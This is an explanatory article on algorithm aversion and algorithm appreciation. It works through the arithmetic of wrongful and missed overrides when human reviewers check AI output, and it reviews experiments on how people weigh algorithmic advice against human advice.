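# Algorithm Aversion, Algorithm Appreciation and Wrongful Overrides of AI Output

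## What makes an override wrongful, and how the errors are counted

In many kinds of work, an algorithm makes a first judgment and a person makes the final decision. For example, a program marks a scan as suspicious and a radiologist decides whether to agree, or a risk formula scores a defendant and a judge decides what to do. "Algorithm" here covers any formula, statistical model or AI system that produces a prediction, recommendation or answer. An override is the reviewer's decision to replace that output with their own. Reviewers are there to catch the algorithm's mistakes, but they can also replace correct outputs. If the algorithm is more accurate than the reviewer on average, a reviewer who overrides it indiscriminately will do this often.

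Psychologists have reported two opposite tendencies in how people treat algorithms. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also watched it beat a human forecaster. In *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that laypeople gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. How much harm either attitude does depends on how often the algorithm is right and what kind of mistake the attitude produces.

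### Why anyone thinks the algorithm is better

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces his conclusion that statistical prediction was about equal or superior to the clinician's in all but one of 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counts. Meehl cautioned that nearly all the studies involved predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and that he often knew little about how skilled the clinicians were.

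One of those studies, by Melton, contains early evidence of the problem with overrides. Fourteen counselors forecast the first-year grades of 543 college entrants. Eleven did worse than a two-variable equation, and the other three did better, but not significantly. Counselors who saw the equation's forecast before making their own still tended to be less accurate than the equation, though this result was of borderline significance. The statistical table did help weak counselors, who predicted as well as the good ones when they used it.

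In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes showed that even a crude formula can predict better than people. He put three facts about graduate students on a common scale and weighted them equally. The total correlated .48 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19, although only 23 of the 111 students figured in that comparison. Dawes thought people were good at knowing what to look for but bad at adding it up. His best illustration is a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, in which expert doctors coded features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. A regression on the coded features predicted how long the patients lived, but the doctors' overall ratings did not.

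In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behavior. According to Dietvorst and colleagues' summary, algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average, and did better far more often than they did worse. This is an average across tasks, so it may not hold for a particular one. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules (2015)* found that diagnostic rules were rarely superior to doctors' judgment in the limited studies then available. In most cases, choosing between the rule and the doctor meant trading missed diagnoses against the number of patients declared free of disease. Whether to defer to an algorithm therefore depends on how it performs on the task at hand. The arithmetic below assumes that the algorithm's error rate is known.

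### The four outcomes

An output is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it. That gives four cases.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Correct acceptance | Wrongful override |
| Output is wrong | Missed override | Correct override |

The two errors are the wrongful override, which replaces an output that was correct (or more accurate than its replacement), and the missed override, which leaves a wrong output in place. "Wrongful" describes the result and does not imply blame. A dermatologist who overrides an AI's "benign" classification on evidence that would have worried any colleague has still made a wrongful override if the mole turns out to be benign.

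Judging reviewers only by how many of the algorithm's mistakes they catch ignores the top row of the table, which contains nearly all the cases when the algorithm is accurate.

### Discrimination and threshold

Two things determine how a reviewer's decisions fall into those four boxes, and signal detection theory separates them. Psychologists use the theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to people who check AI, with a wrong output as the signal.

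Suppose a reviewer finds each output suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap because some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Discrimination is the reviewer's ability to tell the groups apart. The usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"), which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making (2019)* defines as the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the reviewer does no better than chance. The override threshold is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer overrides the output.

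In the standard version of the model, both groups follow bell curves of the same width, and

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs overridden) − z(share of right outputs overridden),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve.

A reviewer who lowers the override threshold catches more wrong outputs but also overrides more right ones, and raising it does the reverse. Only getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones can reduce both errors. Aversion lowers the threshold and appreciation raises it, but neither by itself improves that ability.

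People's thresholds can shift without a significant change in their overall accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some with AI recommendations and some without. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who got recommendations needed less evidence before saying the theme was there, so they made a different mix of mistakes. People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was present, but their thresholds were no different from anyone else's. The experiment measured thresholds for finding a theme, not for finding an AI's error, and the participants were laypeople, so it doesn't settle anything about professional reviewers.

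### One thousand outputs, three reviewers

In a hypothetical example, an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right, so there are 50 errors without a reviewer. Three reviewers then each check the same outputs. They are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones and differ only in their thresholds for overriding the AI.

The suspicious reviewer overrides 80% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones. The z values for these rates are 0.84 and −0.84, so d′ is 1.68. The reviewer catches 40 of the AI's 50 mistakes, leaving 10 missed overrides, but also makes 190 wrongful overrides among the 950 correct outputs. That makes 200 errors in total, compared with 50 for the AI alone.

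The reluctant reviewer overrides only 2% of right outputs, which puts the threshold 2.05 standard deviations above the average suspicion for a right output. Wrong outputs average 1.68 on the same scale, 0.37 below the threshold. About 35.5% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the reviewer catches about 18 mistakes and creates 19. The total is 51 mistakes, one more than with no reviewer.

The ideal reviewer uses the best threshold possible at this level of discrimination. Before anyone looks at a case, the odds are 19 to 1 that the output is right. Overriding therefore makes sense only if the reviewer's level of suspicion is at least 19 times as likely when the output is wrong as when it is right. In the bell-curve model, the threshold is ln(19)/d′ + d′/2 = 1.75 + 0.84 = 2.59. The ideal reviewer would override about 0.5% of right outputs and 18% of wrong ones.

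| Reviewer | Mistakes caught | Missed overrides | Wrongful overrides | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Suspicious | 40 | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Reluctant | 17.8 | 32.2 | 19 | 51.2 |
| Ideal | 9.1 | 40.9 | 4.5 | 45.4 |

The ideal reviewer lets through four out of every five of the AI's mistakes. With a perfectly chosen threshold, this reviewer removes fewer than five errors in a thousand cases, and nobody with the same discrimination can do better, though this could easily look like rubber-stamping to a manager or a court. Halving the AI's errors would take a d′ of about 2.8. At a threshold that favors neither accepting nor overriding, a reviewer with that d′ could override 92% of wrong outputs and only 8% of right ones.

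The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) has warned that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. This is true here even though all three reviewers are far better than chance at spotting mistakes.

### The break-even rule

The general condition takes two lines to derive. Let e be the AI's error rate, h the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. Out of all cases, overriding removes a share e × h of errors and adds a share (1 − e) × f. It helps only if the first is larger:

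e × h > (1 − e) × f, or equivalently h/f > (1 − e)/e.

At an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the reviewer has to override wrong outputs at 19 times the rate of right ones to break even. The suspicious reviewer's ratio is 4, the reluctant reviewer's is 17.8, and the ideal reviewer's is about 38. At an error rate of 1%, the break-even ratio is 99.

For yes-or-no questions, the same rule means that more than half of the overrides have to be correct. Of the suspicious reviewer's 230 overrides, 190 are wrongful. The ideal reviewer makes fewer than 14 overrides, and about a third of them are wrongful. So the fact that a reviewer makes some wrongful overrides isn't evidence that they are doing badly.

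This version of the rule makes two assumptions that often fail. One is that the replacement is right whenever the original was wrong. With yes-or-no questions that's automatic, since there is only one other answer. A doctor choosing among thirty diagnoses can correctly reject the AI's and then pick another wrong one. If the reviewer's replacement for a wrong output is right with probability r, the bar rises to (1 − e)/(e × r). With an AI that errs 5% of the time and a reviewer whose replacements are right half the time, that's 38 instead of 19. (Replacing a right answer with a different one does as much damage as before.)

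The other assumption is that all mistakes are equally harmful. The bar falls in proportion when a missed override does more harm than a wrongful one and rises when it does less, so high stakes justify overriding freely in only one direction. Suppose a missed tumor is 19 times as bad as a needless follow-up, and the AI is wrong in 5% of its "clear" results and 5% of its "tumor" results. When the AI reports "clear", a correct override prevents a missed tumor and a wrongful one causes a needless follow-up, so the bar is 19/19, or 1, and any reviewer better than chance helps. When the AI reports "tumor", the harms are reversed and the bar is 19 × 19, or 361. The radiologist should therefore be quick to override a "clear" result and extremely slow to override a "tumor" result. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems (2023)* also concludes, through a formal analysis,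 that the best reviewer uses two thresholds, depending on what the system has reported.

### Counting only the disagreements

Researchers often can't observe the rates above directly. Accepting the AI's answer doesn't show how a reviewer treats the AI if they would have given that answer anyway. Many experiments therefore ask for a person's own answer first, then show the AI's, and count only the cases where the two differ. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI (2025)*, a person who drops a correct first answer for wrong advice has over-relied, which is a missed override. A person who keeps a wrong first answer against correct advice shows "incorrect self-reliance", which is a wrongful override.

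Rates calculated only from disagreements should be compared with a break-even threshold that is also calculated from disagreements, because the AI is wrong more often in those cases than overall. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases, it was right and the person disagreed, and people then adopted its answer only 34% of the time. In 13% of all cases, it was wrong and the person disagreed, and people kept their own answer 80% of the time.

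Per 100 cases, people correctly overrode the AI about 10 times (80% of 13) and wrongfully overrode it about 14 times (66% of 21). Following the AI every time would have left three or four fewer errors. To break even, people's override rate in disagreements had to be about 1.6 times as high when the AI was wrong as when it was right (21/13), but it was only about 1.2 times as high (80/66). The same rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4, which is poor. People still did better than they would have by ignoring the advice, since they took correct advice about 7 times per 100 cases and wrong advice fewer than 3 times. Melton's counselors showed the same pattern.

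Berger and colleagues blame both weak discrimination and too little reliance on the AI. These findings are averages over very different groups, including specialist doctors and people doing paid tasks online, so they can't show how professionals in particular behave. In some of the datasets, the person with AI advice beat the AI alone.

### When the answer is a number

Forecasts and estimates allow for something between accepting and overriding, because a person can move part of the way. The standard measure is weight on advice:

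weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Weight on advice is 0 if the person ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it. In one task that Logg and colleagues used, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw the advice "163 pounds". The true figure was 164. Someone who first guessed 143 and then moved to 153 would have covered 10 of the 20 pounds between their guess and the advice, giving a weight on advice of 0.5. A partial override like this can also be wrongful, because the final answer would be off by eleven pounds when the advice was off by only one.

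Logg and colleagues note that the usual benchmark for weighting advice from a single randomly chosen person is 0.5, a plain average, and that people typically move only 30–35% of the way toward the advice. An algorithm that is more accurate than the person should get more than half the weight. If neither source leans high or low and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the algorithm is the person's squared error divided by the sum of both squared errors. For an algorithm whose typical error is half the person's, that's 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. So a person can prefer algorithms to human advisers and still give algorithms much too little weight.

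### What changes as AI systems pass their reviewers

Berger and colleagues describe AI as now matching, and sometimes outperforming, people in medical diagnosis, geopolitical forecasting and detecting misinformation. Under the break-even rule, a reviewer who doesn't change can go from useful to harmful as the AI improves. Here is the suspicious reviewer (80% and 20%) with AIs of increasing accuracy, next to the best anyone could do with the same d′ of 1.68.

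| AI error rate | Break-even ratio | Errors per 1,000, AI alone | With the suspicious reviewer | With the ideal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 300 | 200 | 173 |
| 20% | 4 | 200 | 200 | 137 |
| 10% | 9 | 100 | 200 | 82 |
| 5% | 19 | 50 | 200 | 45 |
| 1% | 99 | 10 | 200 | 9.9 |

With the weakest AI, the suspicious reviewer removes a third of the errors. When the AI's error rate is 20%, the same habits leave the number of errors unchanged, and when it is 1%, they multiply the errors by twenty. A reviewer who learned the job well on an early version of a system could be adding many errors a few upgrades later.

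The last column is arguably more worrying, since it shows what remains after the threshold is fully corrected. At a 1% error rate, the ideal reviewer looking at 10,000 outputs catches about three of the AI's 100 mistakes and wrongly overrides about two correct answers. The table holds discrimination constant as the AI improves, but discrimination may well get worse if the remaining mistakes look convincing to people too.

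Private information could keep discrimination high, meaning relevant facts about the case that the reviewer has and the algorithm lacks. For example, a radiologist may know that the patient had surgery at the spot where the AI flags a suspicious shadow, when nothing in the image file records it. A reviewer who has only the same facts as the algorithm and combines them differently is relying on the skill that, on Dawes's evidence, people are worst at.

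## The case that people abandon algorithms after seeing them err

The three reviewers in the worked example kept the same threshold through all thousand cases. Real reviewers may change theirs, because people react to what they have just seen. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person when both make the same mistake. In their example, a commuter leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would go on trusting their own judgment after this, but many would hesitate to use a GPS again if it had made the same mistake.

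Almost every forecaster makes mistakes. If people abandon algorithms after seeing them err, then using an algorithm will be enough to turn people against it, even when it makes fewer mistakes than the person who replaces it.

### How the experiments worked

In the first of five studies, 361 people in a university lab played the part of an MBA admissions officer. They saw information about real applicants, such as test scores, interview ratings and work experience, and forecast each applicant's percentile rank for success among classmates. The measure of success combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer and career progress two years after graduation. The researchers had built a statistical model that made forecasts from the same information.

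The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and also saw the right answers. The third group made their own forecasts and saw the model's, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then made ten forecasts for money, with a dollar for each one that counted and fell within five percentiles of the right answer. Before starting, they had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would count for all ten.

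The control group shows what people think of the model before they know its record. The group that saw only its own forecasts shows whether people lose confidence in themselves after seeing their own mistakes, as they might lose confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes. The group that saw both is the most interesting because its members could directly compare their forecasts with the model's on 15 cases before choosing between them.

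| Study | Participants | Task | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 in the lab | MBA students' success | Model or oneself |
| 2 | 206 in the lab | MBA students' success | Model or oneself (everyone saw both perform) |
| 3a | 410 online | Airline passengers by state | Model or oneself |
| 3b | 1,036 online | Airline passengers by state | Model or oneself |
| 4 | 354 in the lab | MBA students' success | Model or an earlier participant |

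In the airline task, people guessed a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing passengers. They knew its population rank, its number of major airports and three other facts. After ten practice rounds they bet on a single forecast, which paid a dollar if it was perfect and 15 cents less for every place it was off. Study 3b repeated Study 3a with more people. Dietvorst and colleagues ran it to check that Study 3a's result wasn't a fluke, because they had got weaker results in similar earlier studies.

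### What people chose

The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every study. People's forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the MBA task and 90–97% more on the airline task. On the MBA task, the model's forecasts correlated .53 with the real outcomes, compared with .16 for people's. Every group in every study would have earned more by relying on the model's forecasts.

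*Reproducing the original findings*, an online re-analysis of the public data, gives the exact counts for Study 3b. The confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, come from the original paper.

| What people saw first | Chose the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 145 of 267 (54%) | 3.75 | 2.92 |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 (60%) | 3.61 | 2.78 |
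| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 (44%) | 3.34 | 2.83 |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) | 3.36 | 2.90 |

Overall, 57% of the people who had not seen the model perform bet on it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly change people's choices.

The best evidence for the theory comes from the participants who saw both the model and the human perform. Across the five studies, 610 of these 741 participants saw the model beat the human, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. They also seem to have noticed that the model was better. In Study 3b they estimated, on average, that the model was off by 6.5 places and that they were off by 8.3. Most of them still bet on themselves, although the model's forecast would have earned 49 cents on average and a participant's own would have earned 30.

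The confidence ratings show the same imbalance. Watching the model lowered confidence in it in all four studies that could test this, while watching the human lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, where the human was someone other than the participant. The loss of confidence in the model also helped to explain, statistically, why people stopped choosing it.

Confidence doesn't fully explain these choices, though. On the MBA task, people who had watched the model were about as confident in it as in the human, yet they still mostly chose the human. Across the five studies combined, most people who rated the two equally also chose the human. People apparently need to be clearly more confident in an algorithm than in a human before they bet on it, and each mistake they see reduces that extra confidence.

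In Study 2, which varied the payment rule, people were also less likely to choose the model when they only had to come within 20 percentiles. They trusted the model no less than the others did, but the easier target made them more confident in themselves.

### Why a machine's mistake might count for more

One old explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites earlier research in which people expected algorithms to perform almost perfectly, then quickly lost trust in them after even a small error. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. People who had watched the model still expected it to get about 15.

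But people also overrated themselves. The control group expected to get about 17 states exactly right, while participants actually got about 2. After practice, people lowered that estimate to about 8. Expectations of perfect answers therefore fell by about half for both the model and the human, so disappointment alone can't explain why confidence and choices shifted only against the model.

Another explanation is that people think humans can learn and algorithms can't. Participants in Studies 2 to 4 rated the human better than the model at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. If they were right, a person may stop making an error that a formula would repeat. That belief is sensible for a fixed formula, but it was a poor reason to reject the model in these studies, because participants got no feedback during the paid forecasts and so had no way to improve. *Preventing algorithm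 aversion* (2025) provides some evidence that the belief matters. In five studies with 1,167 people, on financial and health tasks, participants used algorithms more when they were labeled as able to learn.

A newer theory depends less on people seeing an algorithm err. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, ran nine studies with 4,820 participants and concluded that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that going from a perfect forecast to one that is off by two feels worse than going from off by ten to off by twelve. This makes people willing to risk larger errors for a chance at a perfect forecast. Suppose the badness of an error grows with its square root. An algorithm that is always off by 4 then has a badness of 2. A person who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half has a larger average error, 5,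 but an average badness of only about 1.6. Someone who judged errors this way would choose the person, even though the algorithm is the better forecaster.

Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes one of these experiments, in which people paid more for a forecasting model with better odds of a perfect answer, even though its average performance and expected earnings were the same as the alternative's. In others, the researchers made the outcome harder to predict, which lowered anyone's chance of a perfect forecast, including the algorithm's. The algorithm still followed the best possible strategy, but people became more likely to choose their own forecasts, even when they recognized that the algorithm was better on average.

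The 2015 airline data don't fit this theory well. Every group in Study 3b thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right, so anyone choosing by the chance of a perfect forecast should have bet on the model. Even among people who thought the model would be perfect more often than they would, watching it perform cut the share who bet on it from 63% to 55%. This 8-point drop is smaller than the 14-point drop in the whole sample, so beliefs about perfection may explain part of the effect, but something else must also contribute.

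Dietvorst suggests, according to Chicago Booth, that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether the algorithm meets some performance target, when they should ask whether it beats the human. In one study, people who were told that the algorithm usually fell short of their goal stuck with human forecasting, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. This would explain why people who rated the two equally chose the human. It would also explain why seeing an algorithm err puts people off it so strongly, since the error shows it missing a target that they never set for the human.

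### Does it happen again, and does trust come back?

*Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (Collins, 2025) gives good reason for caution about this whole literature. Collins read hundreds of its papers and found that fewer than 10% had openly available data, preregistration was rare, and many experiments were too small. The 2015 paper does better, since its data are public and the re-analysis of Study 3b got the same numbers. But rerunning the analysis only checks the calculations. New experiments are needed to test whether the effect is general, and their results are mixed.

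*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) provides the most direct support. Prahl and Van Swol found that after receiving bad advice, people reduced their use of an automated adviser significantly more than their use of a human one. They did not find that people generally used human advice more than automated advice.

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, expected a bad forecast to reduce reliance on an algorithm more than on an expert, but it didn't. Their 87 participants managed flood defenses for ten rounds, using identical water-level forecasts attributed to either an "algorithm" or an "expert". The first forecast was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their tokens. Later forecasts were good. From the first round to the second, the weight participants gave the advice changed by about the same amount in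 both groups. From the second to the tenth, it rose by roughly 0.3 more for the algorithm than for the expert, compared with an average weight of 0.36.

If that's right, people recover trust in an algorithm faster than in an expert after a mistake, provided the algorithm is accurate from then on. But the experiment was small, and its estimate of the first reaction is so imprecise that the algorithm could have lost up to 0.3 more weight than the expert without the researchers detecting it. Participants also saw the forecaster's average error over the previous 34 periods, which may have persuaded them that the miss was a one-off. Reviewers often don't have such a figure.

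The best recent evidence on conversational AI comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In one experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. The adviser argued for the right answer on either all of the first four questions or only two of them, and participants learned the right answer each time. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Participants switched to the AI's answer 90% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions and 55% if it had been right on only two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

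So the AI lost about 35 points after two mistakes, and the human lost about 6. This looks like the double standard that Dietvorst and colleagues described, but the AI started higher, and even with a mixed record it persuaded people about as often as a human with a perfect one. Jones and colleagues also didn't tell participants whether the adviser was a human or an AI, and about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI, so the comparison doesn't purely measure attitudes to machines. An adviser that is right half the time on two-option questions is no better than chance, so participants were right to stop listening to it, whereas participants in the 2015 study abandoned the better forecaster.

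The same paper shows that the loss of trust depends largely on people finding out about the mistakes. In an experiment without feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded people 89% of the time on the fifth question, compared with 90% for an AI that had been right every time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in an AI adviser starts high and falls when people see evidence of errors, rather than building up from nothing.

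### Where the argument is weakest

The 2015 studies didn't test professionals doing their own jobs. The lab participants averaged 21 to 24 years old, and the rest were online workers paid a dollar or two. A radiologist has trained for years, works with the same system every day and is responsible for the result, and any of these could change how much a single error matters.

Two other studies come somewhat closer to testing trained users, but they don't settle the question. *Are engineers more likely to avoid algorithms after they see them err?* (2024) followed 427 people for nine days as they predicted exchange rates or temperatures using inaccurate advice. Engineers used the inaccurate algorithm less and less over time, which may simply have been good judgment. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets identifying aircraft rejected correct AI advice 44.4% of the time, compared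 with 45.1% for the general public. Military training seems to have made little difference to wrongful overrides in this experiment, though it did not examine what happened after an error.

Participants in 2015 also had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none, while a reviewer usually decides case by case. People who can adjust a model's output may also behave differently. Someone who distrusts an AI after a mistake might still accept nine of its next ten outputs. The bets measure which forecaster people preferred overall, not how often they would override the model.

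The effect is also easy to exaggerate. In Study 3b, seeing the model perform changed the choice of about one person in seven, and 43% still bet on it afterward. In Study 3a, the effect was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model win (p = .111). It was significant for the same group in the other three studies that tested it, including a much larger repeat of the same task, so the Study 3a result is more likely due to its sample size than a real exception.

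In Study 3b, 54% of the control group, who had not seen the model err, chose it over their own forecasts, so the study doesn't show a general dislike of algorithms. Still, 54% is low for a model that makes half as much error as people do. Choosing between oneself and an algorithm also depends on people's opinion of themselves, but the effect of seeing the model err also appeared in Study 4 when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

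Finally, nobody knows how the effect changes when the algorithm is far better than the person. At best, the models in these studies made about half as much error as people did. Dietvorst and colleagues assumed that people would keep using an algorithm with a large enough advantage, and thought the question wasn't urgent because algorithms rarely had one. That was reasonable for the statistical models of 2015, but it is less safe to assume about current AI systems.

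### What this predicts for reviewers

If the theory also holds for professional reviewers, they should override the AI more readily for a while after seeing it make an error, and wrongful overrides should cluster in the cases that follow.

The reluctant reviewer from the earlier example overrides 2% of right outputs and about 36% of wrong ones, and the AI errs in 50 of 1,000 cases. Suppose the reviewer learns of ten of those errors and, after each one, spends the next 20 cases behaving like the suspicious reviewer, who overrides 20% of right outputs and 80% of wrong ones. Those 200 cases contain about 190 right outputs, and the reviewer wrongly overrides 38 of them. The other 800 cases contain 760 right outputs, of which the reviewer wrongly overrides only 15. About 70% of the wrongful overrides therefore fall in a fifth of the cases. The extra suspicion catches about four more of the AI's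 mistakes but raises total errors from 51 to 81.

Real behavior shows some evidence of this trade-off. In an experiment in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), nonexperts answered questions about art with an AI that was misleading in 5 trials and correct in 19. People who did better when the AI was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct (a correlation of −.42).

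Reviewers are sometimes right to become more suspicious after an AI makes an error, because errors can come in runs. This can happen after a faulty update, or when a hospital buys a scanner whose images differ from those the AI was trained on. If the AI's error rate over the next 20 cases really is 20%, the reviewer's suspicion does no harm. A burst of overrides after an error is therefore evidence of aversion only if the AI was still as accurate as before.

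The prediction also depends on whether reviewers learn how their cases turned out. Judging by the no-feedback experiment, those who never do should show little of this pattern. But a reviewer who overrides a correct output and never learns it was correct will probably remember it as the AI's mistake, and could trust the AI even less on the next case.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) comes close to testing this directly (DGP stands for data-generating process). The researchers picked out cases where the AI contradicted something a participant was almost certain about and the participant barely moved, presumably because the AI looked wrong to them. On the next task, participants revised their estimates in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Most of that gap seems to come from differences between people, since some hardly ever revise anything. After adjustment for the participant,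 the round and the advice on the current task, the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points and was no longer significant. Participants did still move slightly less far toward the AI's recommendation (p = .021). The effect may therefore be real but very small, at least for laypeople who only suspect that the AI was wrong.

Diminishing sensitivity to error would produce a different pattern of overrides. A preference for near-perfect answers doesn't depend on what happened in the last case, so it should lead to a steady surplus of overrides wherever outcomes are hard to predict, as in Dietvorst and Bharti's examples of medicine and investing. A hospital could then see many wrongful overrides of a good prognosis model even in months when nobody had noticed it making a mistake.

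## The case that people prefer algorithmic advice

In the 2015 experiments, people who hadn't yet seen the model make a mistake were at least as likely to bet on it as on a human. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers kept citing the 2015 paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms. They asked the simpler question of who follows the same advice more closely, someone who thinks it came from an algorithm or someone who thinks it came from people.

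### The same advice under two labels

Earlier studies couldn't clearly show whether people distrust algorithms. Someone who picks their own forecast over an algorithm's may distrust algorithms, or may just be confident in their own judgment. And if a study compares an algorithm with a doctor, people may prefer the doctor because they reasonably guess that the doctor's advice is better.

Logg and colleagues' design avoids both problems. Each participant makes an estimate, sees some advice and then makes a second estimate. Everyone sees the same number and only the label for its source differs, so any difference in how much weight people give the advice must come from what they believe about the source. Both labels are true, because the advice is an average of earlier participants' answers and averaging is a simple algorithm.

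| Experiment | People compared | Task | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 202 | Guess a man's weight from a photo | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1B | 215 | Forecast songs' chart positions | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 1C | 286 | Predict romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 102 | Guess a man's weight from a photo | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Follow-up | 671 | Make another visual estimate | 0.34 | 0.24 |

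The gap is between 0.10 and 0.16 every time. In Experiment 1A, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and gave the advice the average weight for its label would end up at 152 pounds if it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, and 149 if it was labeled as coming from a person. The true figure was 164, so the algorithm label made people slightly more accurate. People's confidence in their answers rose by almost nine points out of 100 with the algorithm label and by between four and five with the human label. Participants who were better with numbers moved further toward the algorithm, and older participants followed it as much as younger ones did.

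Experiment 1B is probably the most convincing. Participants forecast the positions of ten songs on the Billboard Hot 100. Those in the human group read that the advice combined the forecasts of 275 people, which is a good reason to take it seriously, but they moved their own forecasts only a fifth of the way toward it. The other group was told only that the advice came from an algorithm.

Experiment 1C used the most subjective task the researchers could think of. Participants read a description of a woman named Julia (or a man named Mike), saw a photo of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny Julia would find him and how much she would enjoy dinner with him. Even here, they gave more weight to the algorithm.

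Experts on judgment did not predict this result. In Experiment 1D, 119 academic researchers, recruited largely through the mailing list of a society for the study of decision making, looked at the materials from Experiment 1C and predicted its outcome, with a chance of a $100 bonus for accuracy. On average, they expected people to give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. People had actually given the algorithm's advice more weight, by nearly as much. Senior researchers did no better than graduate students.

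Experiment 2 let some participants choose directly between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person, and 39 of 52 (75%) chose the algorithm. But the person was a single fellow participant, and it is sensible to prefer almost any calculation to one stranger's guess about a photo. The result shows that people will pick an algorithm when offered both, but not that they overrate algorithms.

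Participants in the follow-up experiment gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's, but they also underused the algorithm's advice more. They learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, while the algorithm drew on 314 people. The best weights are about 0.5 for the one person and almost 1 for the average of 314, because the participant's own guess is only one more opinion among 315. Participants gave the human advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's advice 0.34, so they fell short of the best weights by about 0.26 for the human and almost 0.66 for the algorithm.

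Automation neglect means giving an algorithm's output less weight than the evidence warrants, and automation bias means giving it more. Algorithm appreciation means giving algorithmic advice more weight than human advice, so it can occur with either neglect or bias. In Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice, but still less than the evidence warranted.

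### Does this contradict algorithm aversion?

Logg and colleagues say the two papers' findings don't conflict, because their own participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. On this view, people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust when they see errors, so the papers describe different stages of the same process.

Seeing an algorithm err probably matters, but it doesn't reliably turn a preference for algorithmic advice into a preference for human advice. Logg and colleagues cite experiments by Dijkstra in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought a computer "expert system" had produced it, and continued to do so after seeing the system err. *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, by Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, reports two preregistered studies in which participants saw feedback showing that the algorithm was good but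 imperfect. The researchers expected aversion and wanted to test a remedy for it, but participants discounted identical advice less when they thought it came from an algorithm. Prahl and Van Swol, however, found that people's use of advice fell more after bad advice from an automated adviser than after bad advice from a human one.

Whose estimate the algorithm is up against matters at least as much as whether people have seen it perform. In Experiment 3, Logg and colleagues used the airline task from the 2015 paper and had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, before anyone had seen the model perform. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. That difference of 22 percentage points is larger than the 14-point drop caused by seeing the model perform in the larger of the 2015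 airline studies, though the comparison is rough because the samples were different.

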